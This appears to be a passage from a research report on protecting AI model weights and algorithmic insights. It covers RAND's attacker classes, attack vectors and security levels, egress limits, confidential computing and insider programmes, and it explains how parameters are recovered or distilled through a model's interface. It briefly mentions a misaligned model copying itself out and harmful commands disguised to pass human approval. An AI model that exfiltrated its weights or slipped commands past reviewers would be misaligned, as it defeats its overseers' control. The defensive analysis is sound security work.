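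Serving machines also give some cover for the theft, because they send data out all day, whereas a storage machine that suddenly sends terabytes to the internet is conspicuous. This cover is limited because the weights are so much larger than the answers. If the weights take up two terabytes, they are as large as a billion answers of 2,000 characters each, which makes limits on outgoing data a plausible defence. The answers also carry some information about the weights, which a patient customer can exploit without breaking into anything.

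### Five classes of attacker

The likelihood of these attacks depends on who attempts them. RAND sorts operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security training, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
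| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual criminal hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state support | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of published research, for years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

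The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state that has already built its tools and networks can reuse them at little extra cost, so estimates based on the cost of developing an attack from scratch understate what such a state can afford. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

RAND then lists 38 attack vectors. Each is a way of getting closer to the weights, and a real theft would usually need several in a row. The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, attacks specific to AI, reaching isolated networks or picking up stray signals, physical entry, supply chain attacks, and recruiting or pressuring people. RAND included a vector if there was evidence that somebody had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought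 it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and related fields to judge feasibility. The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector, commented on the draft scores and debated them in workshops. The published score is a rounded summary of their views on a scale of 1 to 5. Each step covers 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of success of up to 20 per cent to 5 for more than 80 per cent.

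The chance is for one attempt by one attacker from the class on an average technology company with ordinary defences. It also allows for the attacker deciding that the attempt is not worth the risk. An attempt succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

### Four ways in

The scores for four vectors from different categories show how much the class of attacker matters.

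| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a known flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking an employee into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising a supplier's services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If a software fix has been published but not installed, attackers can still use the flaw to run code on the machine. RAND's examples include the break-in at LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords. The attackers first exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. The attackers installed a program that recorded keystrokes, then used the employee's password to get into sensitive company material. Keeping the company's own servers up to date would not have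 stopped the attack on the home computer.

In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by tricking people into giving up an employee's login and getting past the second check, a confirmation in an app on the employee's phone. The attacker used these credentials to reach the company's security software, and used that software to run code on more machines. Running code on many computers at once helps defenders respond quickly, but a thief with the right password can use the same tool. RAND puts a crime syndicate's chance of success at tricking people in this way above 80 per cent.

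Insiders are a harder problem because they already have access. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade, and her recruiters picked her because she opposed American policy in Central America. In 2023 the authorities arrested two US Navy sailors for passing military information to China in return for bribes. RAND stresses that recruiters need not reveal who they work for. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might meet somebody who claims to be trying to slow it down, and hand over files without learning which government receives them. The experts gave the two lowest classes of attacker a score of 1, which suggests they did not expect a lone hacker with a few thousand dollars to recruit an insider.

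Attackers can get in through a supplier even if nobody at the target makes a mistake. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in updates to network-management software that thousands of organisations had installed. The victims included the Pentagon, the American government's cybersecurity agency, and Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, all three of which supply AI developers. Another attack, closer to the training cluster, hit a test version of PyTorch, free software that researchers use to write and train many models. Somebody replaced one of the packages PyTorch depends on with a malicious one, which extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it.

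Physical entry can also be simple. Attackers who posed as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders at the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. RAND estimates that a crime syndicate has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of gaining direct physical access to a sensitive system, and an OC5 operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance.

### What the scores measure

These figures are expert estimates; nobody counted how many attempts on AI companies succeeded. The cases above show that a method can get an attacker into a well-defended organisation, but none was a theft of weights, and they do not show that the attacker could then remove several terabytes without anyone noticing.

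The way RAND combined the scores with evidence may also push some of them upwards. RAND sensibly set aside an expert's opinion when known cases contradicted it, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not carry out an attack that its members had already carried out. But one public success is enough to refute a claim that an attack is impossible, and claims that an attack is easy are seldom refuted because failed attempts rarely become public. Undiscovered attacks have the opposite effect on the scores, and we cannot tell from the scores which effect is larger.

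Readers can also misuse the scores by treating a single score as the chance of losing the weights. If a theft needs three independent steps and each scores 4, the chance that all three succeed is between 0.6³ and 0.8³, or about 22 to 51 per cent. Repeated attempts raise the chance of theft. An attack with a 5 per cent chance of success scores 1, but a state that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

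Chaining is especially misleading for OC3, which groups criminal syndicates with insiders because stopping either takes a similar level of investment. Each score describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack. An employee may be better at one attack and a syndicate at another, so a chain built from the OC3 column can describe an attacker with both a syndicate's skills and an employee's access.

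The experts agreed most about the three lower classes of attacker (OC1 to OC3) and about ordinary hacking, and much less about states, physical entry and human sources. By the published scores, nine vectors are unlikely to work for OC1 to OC3 but become more feasible for OC4 or OC5 (RAND counts eight). These include planting a job candidate, disabling electronic locks and cameras, and armed break-ins. A company that defends only against criminals could reasonably ignore all nine, so its security budget depends heavily on which adversaries it chooses to defend against.

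The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly, including tricking employees, guessing passwords and all five attacks specific to AI. It already suspected that language models would make personalised fraudulent messages cheaper to produce. If software can do work that used to take a team, a person with an OC2 budget may now be capable of an OC3 operation. The examples given for the five classes would then be out of date, though the classes themselves would still apply because they describe capacity.

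### Know-how as a target

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the framework to "algorithmic insights", the unpublished techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They keep the five attacker classes unchanged. Algorithmic insights include methods for training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it efficiently, but not the weights, the raw data or anything already public.

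Stolen weights can be used immediately but become outdated as the model does. A stolen technique is useful only to somebody with enough chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every later model they build. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computation as its rivals to get the same result.

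A technique is also far smaller than a model. A spy who could pick up 100 bits per second from the electrical signals or sounds that a machine gives off would need about 5,000 years to collect two terabytes of weights. A 2,000-character description of a new training method would take less than three minutes, and a 256-bit encryption key less than three seconds. Such signals matter for weights only because a thief who has the key may be able to decrypt a copy obtained by other means.

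Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect: its size and complexity, the number of people who need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. A training method may exist as code on several laptops, in a document, in a slide presentation and in the memories of the people who devised it, so deleting some copies leaves the others. A developer can withdraw a departing employee's access to a weight file, but the employee will still remember the method. Even the most valuable ideas can be small. Participants in the study's workshop thought that something as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea behind current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

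The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new:

- drawing information out of someone in conversation
- former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

The total happens to equal the earlier 38 plus these six, but the lists differ in other ways. For example, the later list omits password guessing and distillation, and now has separate entries for seduction and front companies.

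Five insight security levels correspond to the five attacker classes, and each adds to the protection the weights already need. The main idea is to compartmentalise knowledge so that few people have all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, monitoring for insider threats and a ban on personal devices for AI research. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so that even a planted employee should reach only one area of knowledge. Level 5 confines the work to isolated, guarded facilities with living quarters on site, prohibits remote work and restricts travel.

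It is doubtful that a research company could still do good research under level 5. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which compartments prevent, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their experts mostly agreed that strong measures help against states and cost a great deal, but disagreed about when they are worth it. People with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielding against stray signals were necessary, while most people from intelligence agencies thought them essential.

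The evidence for these levels is thinner than the evidence for weights. It comes from 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely and in their own time. They marked each vector as feasible or not for each class, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore reflects how many experts thought an attack possible, not how likely it is to succeed. Comparing these scores with the 2024 ones can't show, for example, that ideas are twice as easy to steal as weights. The stronger argument is based on the size of ideas and the number of places they can be, and it doesn't depend on the scores.

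### Known thefts

Public evidence of stolen weights is scarce, and counting other kinds of loss can easily make it look more plentiful. In 2024 RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably. Meta's model leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024.

Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Meta had been giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a link to the files appeared on the forum 4chan about a week after Meta began taking applications. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had released a compressed copy of an older model. Both cases show the danger of handing out copies, but they provide little evidence about how well a developer can protect weights that never leave its own machines.

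In an experiment, researchers recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models, the table that turns tokens into numbers, by sending queries through the ordinary interface. The rest of each model stayed secret. Models that customers have adapted for their own use can also be stolen. They can be valuable to the customer without giving a thief the developer's best model. Hosting companies such as Fireworks AI, which intruders breached in 2026, store these models.

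Examples of source code theft are easier to find. The hacking group Lapsus$ stole some of Microsoft's code, and the intruders in Operation Aurora, an earlier attack on Google, were able to alter code there. Code can reveal how a company trains and runs its models, and it may contain passwords to more of the company's systems. But it does not contain the weights, so a thief who has only the code must still pay to train the model.

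RAND's count ends in 2024, so it excludes any later thefts, and it would probably miss the most serious ones even in the years it covers. The Meta and Mistral leaks became public because somebody put the files online. A state or competitor that copied a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it because the original files would still be in place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

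## Controls against weight theft

A developer may never find out that somebody has copied its weights, so most controls have to work before or during the copying. RAND sorts these controls into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number. Each level has a benchmark that lists the minimum measures a system would need. The benchmarks are a guide for security teams, and nobody certifies companies against them.

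### What each security level adds

| Level | Meant to withstand | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security tools, encryption of weights where practical |
| SL2 | Capable individual hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
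| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, verified hardware, eight independent layers |

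Each security level (SL) includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND generally placed a control at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it addresses. Bribery is unlikely to work for the two lowest classes of attacker, so controls on insiders begin at SL3. However, RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

A system meets SL1 to SL4 if it can "likely" thwart the attackers that level covers, but for SL5 a plausible claim that it can is enough. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

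The number of layers matters only if they are independent. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer, two independent layers let the attacker through 9 per cent of the time, four layers 0.8 per cent, and eight layers less than 0.01 per cent. Adding a 2 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, a single weakness that opens every layer at once, such as a stolen administrator account, raises these figures to 10.8, 2.8 and 2.0 per cent. Going from four layers to eight then achieves very little, and the money would be better spent on finding what the layers share.

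### Fewer copies, fewer people and narrower access

A developer has to protect every copy of the weights, so the simplest control is to keep fewer copies. At SL2 the developer keeps weights off laptops and tracks the copies on its network, and at SL3 it moves them to centrally managed storage on dedicated machines. This blocks theft from forgotten checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies. It is less convenient for researchers, and serving a popular model still requires many copies. The control fails if the inventory misses even one copy, no matter how well the others are guarded.

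RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. As a hypothetical example, if each authorised person independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights, the chance that at least one is willing is 63 per cent with 100 people and 18 per cent with 20.

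Two-person authorisation requires a second employee to approve any sensitive action, so a thief needs an accomplice. If each employee again has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal, the chance that at least two are willing is 26 per cent among 100 employees and 1.7 per cent among 20. Two-person authorisation and limiting access therefore work much better together than either does alone. These figures overstate the risk because willing thieves may not find each other, and understate it because someone may be recruiting staff.

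They also assume that an honest second person would notice something wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains discouraging evidence from a different kind of approval. Anthropic's coding assistant usually asks employees to approve a command before running it, unless they have already allowed that type of command. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop paying attention. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer and get more thought, but anyone who approves them all day could also stop paying attention.

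In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues propose a stricter version of the two-person rule that requires at least one of the two people to belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Software can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret between two people so that neither part works alone. In guidance they reproduce, the US standards agency NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder and warns that the rule can delay an emergency response. An intruder who takes over two employees' accounts can satisfy the rule without recruiting anyone. Physical login keys and a list of approved devices, both of which Anthropic uses, make that harder.

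Most people who work with a model need to run or adjust it, and very few need to copy the weight file. A narrow interface lets users send requests to the weights and get results back without opening the file. At SL3, RAND asks that the interface's code be small and use as little outside software as possible, because each imported library gives attackers another part to compromise. At SL4, the interfaces to the outside run on specialised hardware. RAND thinks a well-made interface removes much of the conflict over how many people should have access.

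The rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose would make research harder. Nobody could write and run code interactively next to the weights, and every program would first have to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature. A researcher examining a model's internals to see why it behaves oddly may need to make a dozen small code changes in an afternoon, and each revised program would need testing and signing. The control fails if the interface has a flaw or if someone makes an exception for a favourite tool.

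### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It relies on weights being very large compared with the answers a model produces. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. A cap of 10 megabits per second increases that to about 9.3 days.

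Thieves can do better than this in several ways. They can compress the weights, accepting a somewhat worse model in return for a smaller file, and they can send different pieces through different exits. They may also do worse, if using an exit's full capacity would set off an alarm. Write P for the number of parameters, b for the bits per parameter after compression, k for the number of exits, r for the cap on each exit, and f for the fraction of each cap that the thief can use without being stopped. The time needed is

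time = (P × b) / (k × r × f)

| Case, for one trillion parameters | Time for a full copy |
|---|---|
| 8 bits, one exit at 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 8 bits, one exit at 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| Compressed to 4 bits, one exit at 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days |
| 8 bits, five exits at 10 Mbit/s each | 1.9 days |
| Compressed to 4 bits, five exits at 10 Mbit/s each | 22 hours |
| As in the row above, but using only 1 per cent of each cap | 93 days |

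A cap on the data leaving through each exit gives little protection unless the developer also limits the number of exits. A model served from five data centres has at least five exits, and a thief with access to all of them can take a fifth of the weight file from each.

The cap also has to be high enough for legitimate traffic. For example, a commercial service that sends out a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, needs a combined cap of at least 32 Mbit/s. If the developer sets the cap at twice the average traffic to cope with busy hours, a thief can use the spare 32 Mbit/s to copy the weights in 2.9 days without slowing any answers. Without spare capacity, the thief has to hide the data inside ordinary answers. If 1 per cent of the traffic can carry hidden data, a copy takes 289 days.

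The developer would have to keep total outgoing traffic below about 0.25 Mbit/s for the theft to take at least a year, even if the thief used the whole allowance. That limit allows roughly 8,000 tokens per second, or 160 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each. A research team could perhaps work within it, but a public service with tens of thousands of simultaneous users could not.

This may explain a dispute that RAND described as heated. Some of its experts called output limits incredibly useful and said they hardly affect legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Each side could be right about a different system. Thiergart and colleagues say that the model must be much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that the developer otherwise needs other controls. They suggest reducing outgoing traffic by removing a model's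 intermediate reasoning from its answers or by combining results before sending them out.

How long a network cap must delay copying depends on how quickly the security team would notice the theft. A nine-day delay helps if the team notices within a week, but RAND points out that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Against such attackers, the cap has to work even if nobody notices, so the developer should compare the copying time with the period for which the model will be worth stealing. Anyone who controls the administrator's account can change a cap set in software, which is why RAND's SL4 benchmark and the SL5 draft both put the limit in hardware. A network cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

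### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption lets the developer concentrate on guarding a key of a few hundred bits instead of a terabyte of weights. Keeping the key inside a chip that can use it but cannot reveal it is safer still. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, with hardware-based encryption for stored copies. This blocks theft from backups, discarded disks and tapped cables. The drawbacks are modest unless the developer loses a key. RAND's SL5 benchmark excludes any way of recovering keys because attackers could use it too, so losing a key could mean losing the model permanently.

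Ordinary encryption does not protect weights while the model runs, because the chip needs them in readable form. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing. Thiergart and colleagues propose a design in which the manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each AI accelerator. When the accelerator starts, it measures the software it has loaded and signs the result, a procedure called attestation. The developer's key server checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and the software is on the approved list. The accelerator then blocks the rest of the machine from accessing its memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the results before anything else can read them.

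With confidential computing, an administrator who controls the machine would see only encrypted data. This is especially useful to a developer that runs its model on a cloud company's computers, because the developer no longer has to trust everyone on the cloud company's staff. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they considered it not yet ready for production.

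Commercial accelerators still fell short of the design in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose weights even if the accelerator works correctly. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist, so products sold as "confidential" are not meant to protect weights from a corrupt technician who opens the machine.

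Software can defeat the scheme even when the hardware is secure, because attestation proves which program is running but not that it is safe. Thiergart and colleagues are particularly concerned about composition attacks, which chain together permitted operations to get data out. For example, copying a block of memory and sending a result are both normal operations, but doing one after the other may send out a piece of the weights. Current products do not prevent this. One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task, and does not require a trusted main processor. Another is to merge the calculations into a few larger programs and verify that no combination of them leaks anything. This second approach needs no help from chip makers but creates more work for the developer's engineers.

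### Insider programmes

An insider programme tries to identify employees who might misuse the access that technical controls allow them. At SL3, it includes a way to report concerns and monitoring of everyone who handles weights. SL4 adds vetting of investors and occasional tests of employees' integrity. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five tiers by level of access. Staff in the lowest tier get baseline checks, while those in the highest tiers face verified interviews, intensive monitoring of their work on sensitive systems, and restrictions that continue after they leave.

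Controls against insiders can have legal and cultural drawbacks. NIST's guidance notes that some insider crimes follow visible signs such as lasting resentment or quarrels with colleagues, but using personnel records to look for them raises serious privacy concerns. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. A company that recruits researchers by promising open discussion may lose some of them if it starts testing their loyalty.

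Patient spies can defeat even strong vetting programmes. Ana Montes did so inside American intelligence, which vets its staff far more thoroughly than any private company can. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether governments must take part. In the meantime, they rely on two-person authorisation to limit what one undetected spy can do.

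### Physical isolation and the SL5 draft

The strictest control is an air gap, which disconnects the machines from all outside networks and forces a remote attacker to find a physical way in. Thiergart and colleagues describe this control in detail in their draft for the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The Task Force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The web edition of the draft, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), lists 43 controls in 10 families and includes an update from June 2026.

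Thiergart and colleagues propose two zones. The outer zone is an air-gapped network where researchers work and where AI systems can run experiments in confined environments. The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, small isolated networks that hold the weights and run only approved code. Answers and results can pass from an enclave to the outer zone, but only at the capped rate. The outer zone may connect several sites through encrypted links. Each link has at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

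The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. They are shielded against stray electronic signals, and their entrances have two interlocking doors that admit only authorised people. Two of the most thoroughly vetted employees must be present at all times. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals except for classified work. A developer that follows ordinary standards would therefore need different buildings, which take years to plan and build.

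An air-gapped system still needs software and data from outside, and either can carry an attack. The draft sends all outside data through a separate holding area for screening, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Equipment can also arrive already compromised. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its attack vectors, and cites Iran's nuclear programme as one of the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

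The cap on outgoing data makes it harder to train one model across several data centres. The data centres regularly exchange updates, and a full update contains a number for every parameter, so it can be about as large as the weights. A cap low enough to stop the weights from leaving also stops these updates. The draft therefore requires staff to use encrypted disks to move anything larger than the cap allows. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that data centres could combine their results once a day in this way. They admit that the rule may make training across several sites infeasible and ask for better ideas.

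This first version covers only measures that developers must prepare years ahead, and it leaves out controls aimed specifically at a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out. Experts from AI companies and government helped develop the design, but no developer has yet shown that a laboratory can operate under it.

### What the companies have committed to

RAND noted in 2024 that voluntary safety frameworks such as those published by Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet contain concrete security plans. Both companies have since contributed to the SL5 draft, whose acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former Google DeepMind CISO. Thiergart and colleagues add that being acknowledged does not imply endorsement. Helping to write the standard also does not commit a company to meeting it.

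In May 2025 Anthropic announced egress limits, two-person authorisation and control over the software on employees' computers as part of its ASL-3 protections. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* lists ten controls, including those three, hourly logins for privileged accounts, separation between networks, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations even if the password is correct. Anthropic says the egress limit makes theft of several terabytes slower and easier to detect, but does not claim that it makes such theft impossible.

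Despite the similar name, Anthropic's ASL-3 aims for less protection than RAND's SL3. The attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop exclude states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. They are the people best placed to steal the weights, and SL3 is meant to withstand them, so ASL-3's stated aim on insiders is closer to SL2. Anthropic says that defending against the excluded groups would take more investment than it has made so far.

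The October 2026 update to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a July 2027 target for completing a "strong majority" of the improvements on an internal list, which now also covers the physical security of data centres. According to the roadmap, AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the models most worth stealing may arrive several months before most of these improvements are in place.

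The description of the ten controls is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can verify very little of it. Anthropic does not give the size of its cap or the number of people with access, and it removed part of its account of two-person approval for reasons of public safety. This secrecy is sensible because the details could help a thief, but it prevents readers from calculating how much protection the cap provides. The descriptions also change. Anthropic issued another risk report in August, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes many of its revisions, including some to the appendix on weight security, to the growing hacking ability of AI models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the policy behind these reports, argues that the company can alter the contents at any time, so the arrangement rests on trust.

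An inspector with access to confidential details could narrow the gap without publishing them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that leading developers hire independent evaluators to publish reviews of their risk reports. Anthropic (2026) also wants the law to count unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident, but that would help only with thefts that somebody notices. Successful tests of the controls would be better evidence, and RAND's SL4 benchmark includes regular automated and manual attempts to extract the weights.

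### SL5 and the pace of research

SL4 is already demanding, but an objection to the essay *The Checklist* offers a reason to aim for SL5. *The Checklist* proposes defending early transformative AI against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. One commenter objects that the most sophisticated attackers are the ones who would come. A model that could speed up a country's research would be among the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal, so it would attract a top-priority operation.

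Those who think SL5 is within reach expect government help and careful design to keep the cost down. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. Thiergart and colleagues try to preserve speed by applying the strictest rules only inside the enclaves and allowing quick experiments in the outer zone. They also expect more of the most capable models' value to come from internal research and less from sales to customers. If they are right, a developer can accept a low cap on outgoing data, because few answers need to leave.

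Sceptics doubt that a company can move to isolated networks in time. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It ran a trial anyway. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The trial is the most relevant evidence so far, but Anthropic's update gives no figure for the loss, and the trial mostly left out the physical controls that would make daily work harder.

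The hardest case for both positions is a model that a company uses for its own research and also sells. The SL5 draft covers internal use only, and RAND's benchmark makes an exception for weights in production, where it calls for further research. But if customers use the same weights as the researchers, a thief can ignore the enclave and attack the servers that face the internet. A developer could keep its best model in-house and sell a weaker one, but it would lose income that pays for the research. Or it could wait to sell each model until a better one has replaced it in the laboratory. Waiting would cost less, but the delay would have to be long enough for the older weights to lose most of their value to a state.

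## Copying a model through its interface

Controls on the weight file don't protect against a customer who sends questions and keeps the answers. People use "model theft" for three different things. Parameter recovery means calculating some of the model's exact parameters from its outputs, and has so far worked for a tiny part of a commercial model. Distillation means training a second model on the outputs, which produces an imperfect imitation of the whole model. Unauthorised use, for example with a leaked key, copies nothing but gives access to the original's full ability until somebody cuts it off.

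### Recovering exact parameters

Before writing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's width. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers, a and b, and its final layer calculates the four scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores.

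| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third set of scores is twice the first plus the second. Every later set will also be some mixture of the first two, so the attacker can infer that the width is two. The attacker can also build a working final layer from the first two sets of scores. It gives the same outputs as the real one, but from a different pair of hidden numbers, and the attacker can't tell from the scores which pair the model really uses. Researchers describe a layer recovered in this way as recovered "up to a transformation".

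Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. The interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens, which developers use to steer a model's output. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features over many queries to reconstruct the scores for all tokens.

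| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The attack costs little but recovers only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the final layer holds about 262 million numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it.

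OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. Refusing requests that use the bias and the probabilities together makes the attack about ten times as expensive, while honest developers can still use either feature on its own. Removing the bias would stop these attacks but would also break legitimate software. Because an attacker can open several accounts, limiting the number of biased queries about any one prompt would require the provider to track queries across all its users, which creates a privacy risk.

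In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, tested noise as a defence on a toy model. Random noise as large as the scores made the recovered matrix less accurate, but an attacker could still recover the width. Khilar also looked one layer deeper and built networks with different parameters that gave identical outputs to within rounding error. In one example, an attacker could not determine 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in a matrix. That proportion follows from the toy's design, in which the inputs vary in only 8 of 64 possible directions, so it can't be used to predict the proportion in a commercial model. The undetermined numbers may not matter much to an attacker either, because any set that gives the same outputs will do. The greater obstacle is that the lower layers are nonlinear, so the simple algebra used on the last layer no longer works.

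### Training an imitation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers. The developer then trains another model, the student, to give similar answers to the same prompts. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

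A small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes a published 2024 study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

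A model's reasoning trace, the steps it writes on the way to an answer, can be more useful than the answer for training a copy. If a programmer asks why a program crashes, the answer may be one corrected line, while the trace may also contain two wrong guesses and the check that ruled out each one. Training a student model on the trace gives it an example of how to search for a solution, as well as the solution itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide the full traces, but someone copying the model can still train another model to write plausible reasoning from the question and the visible answer.

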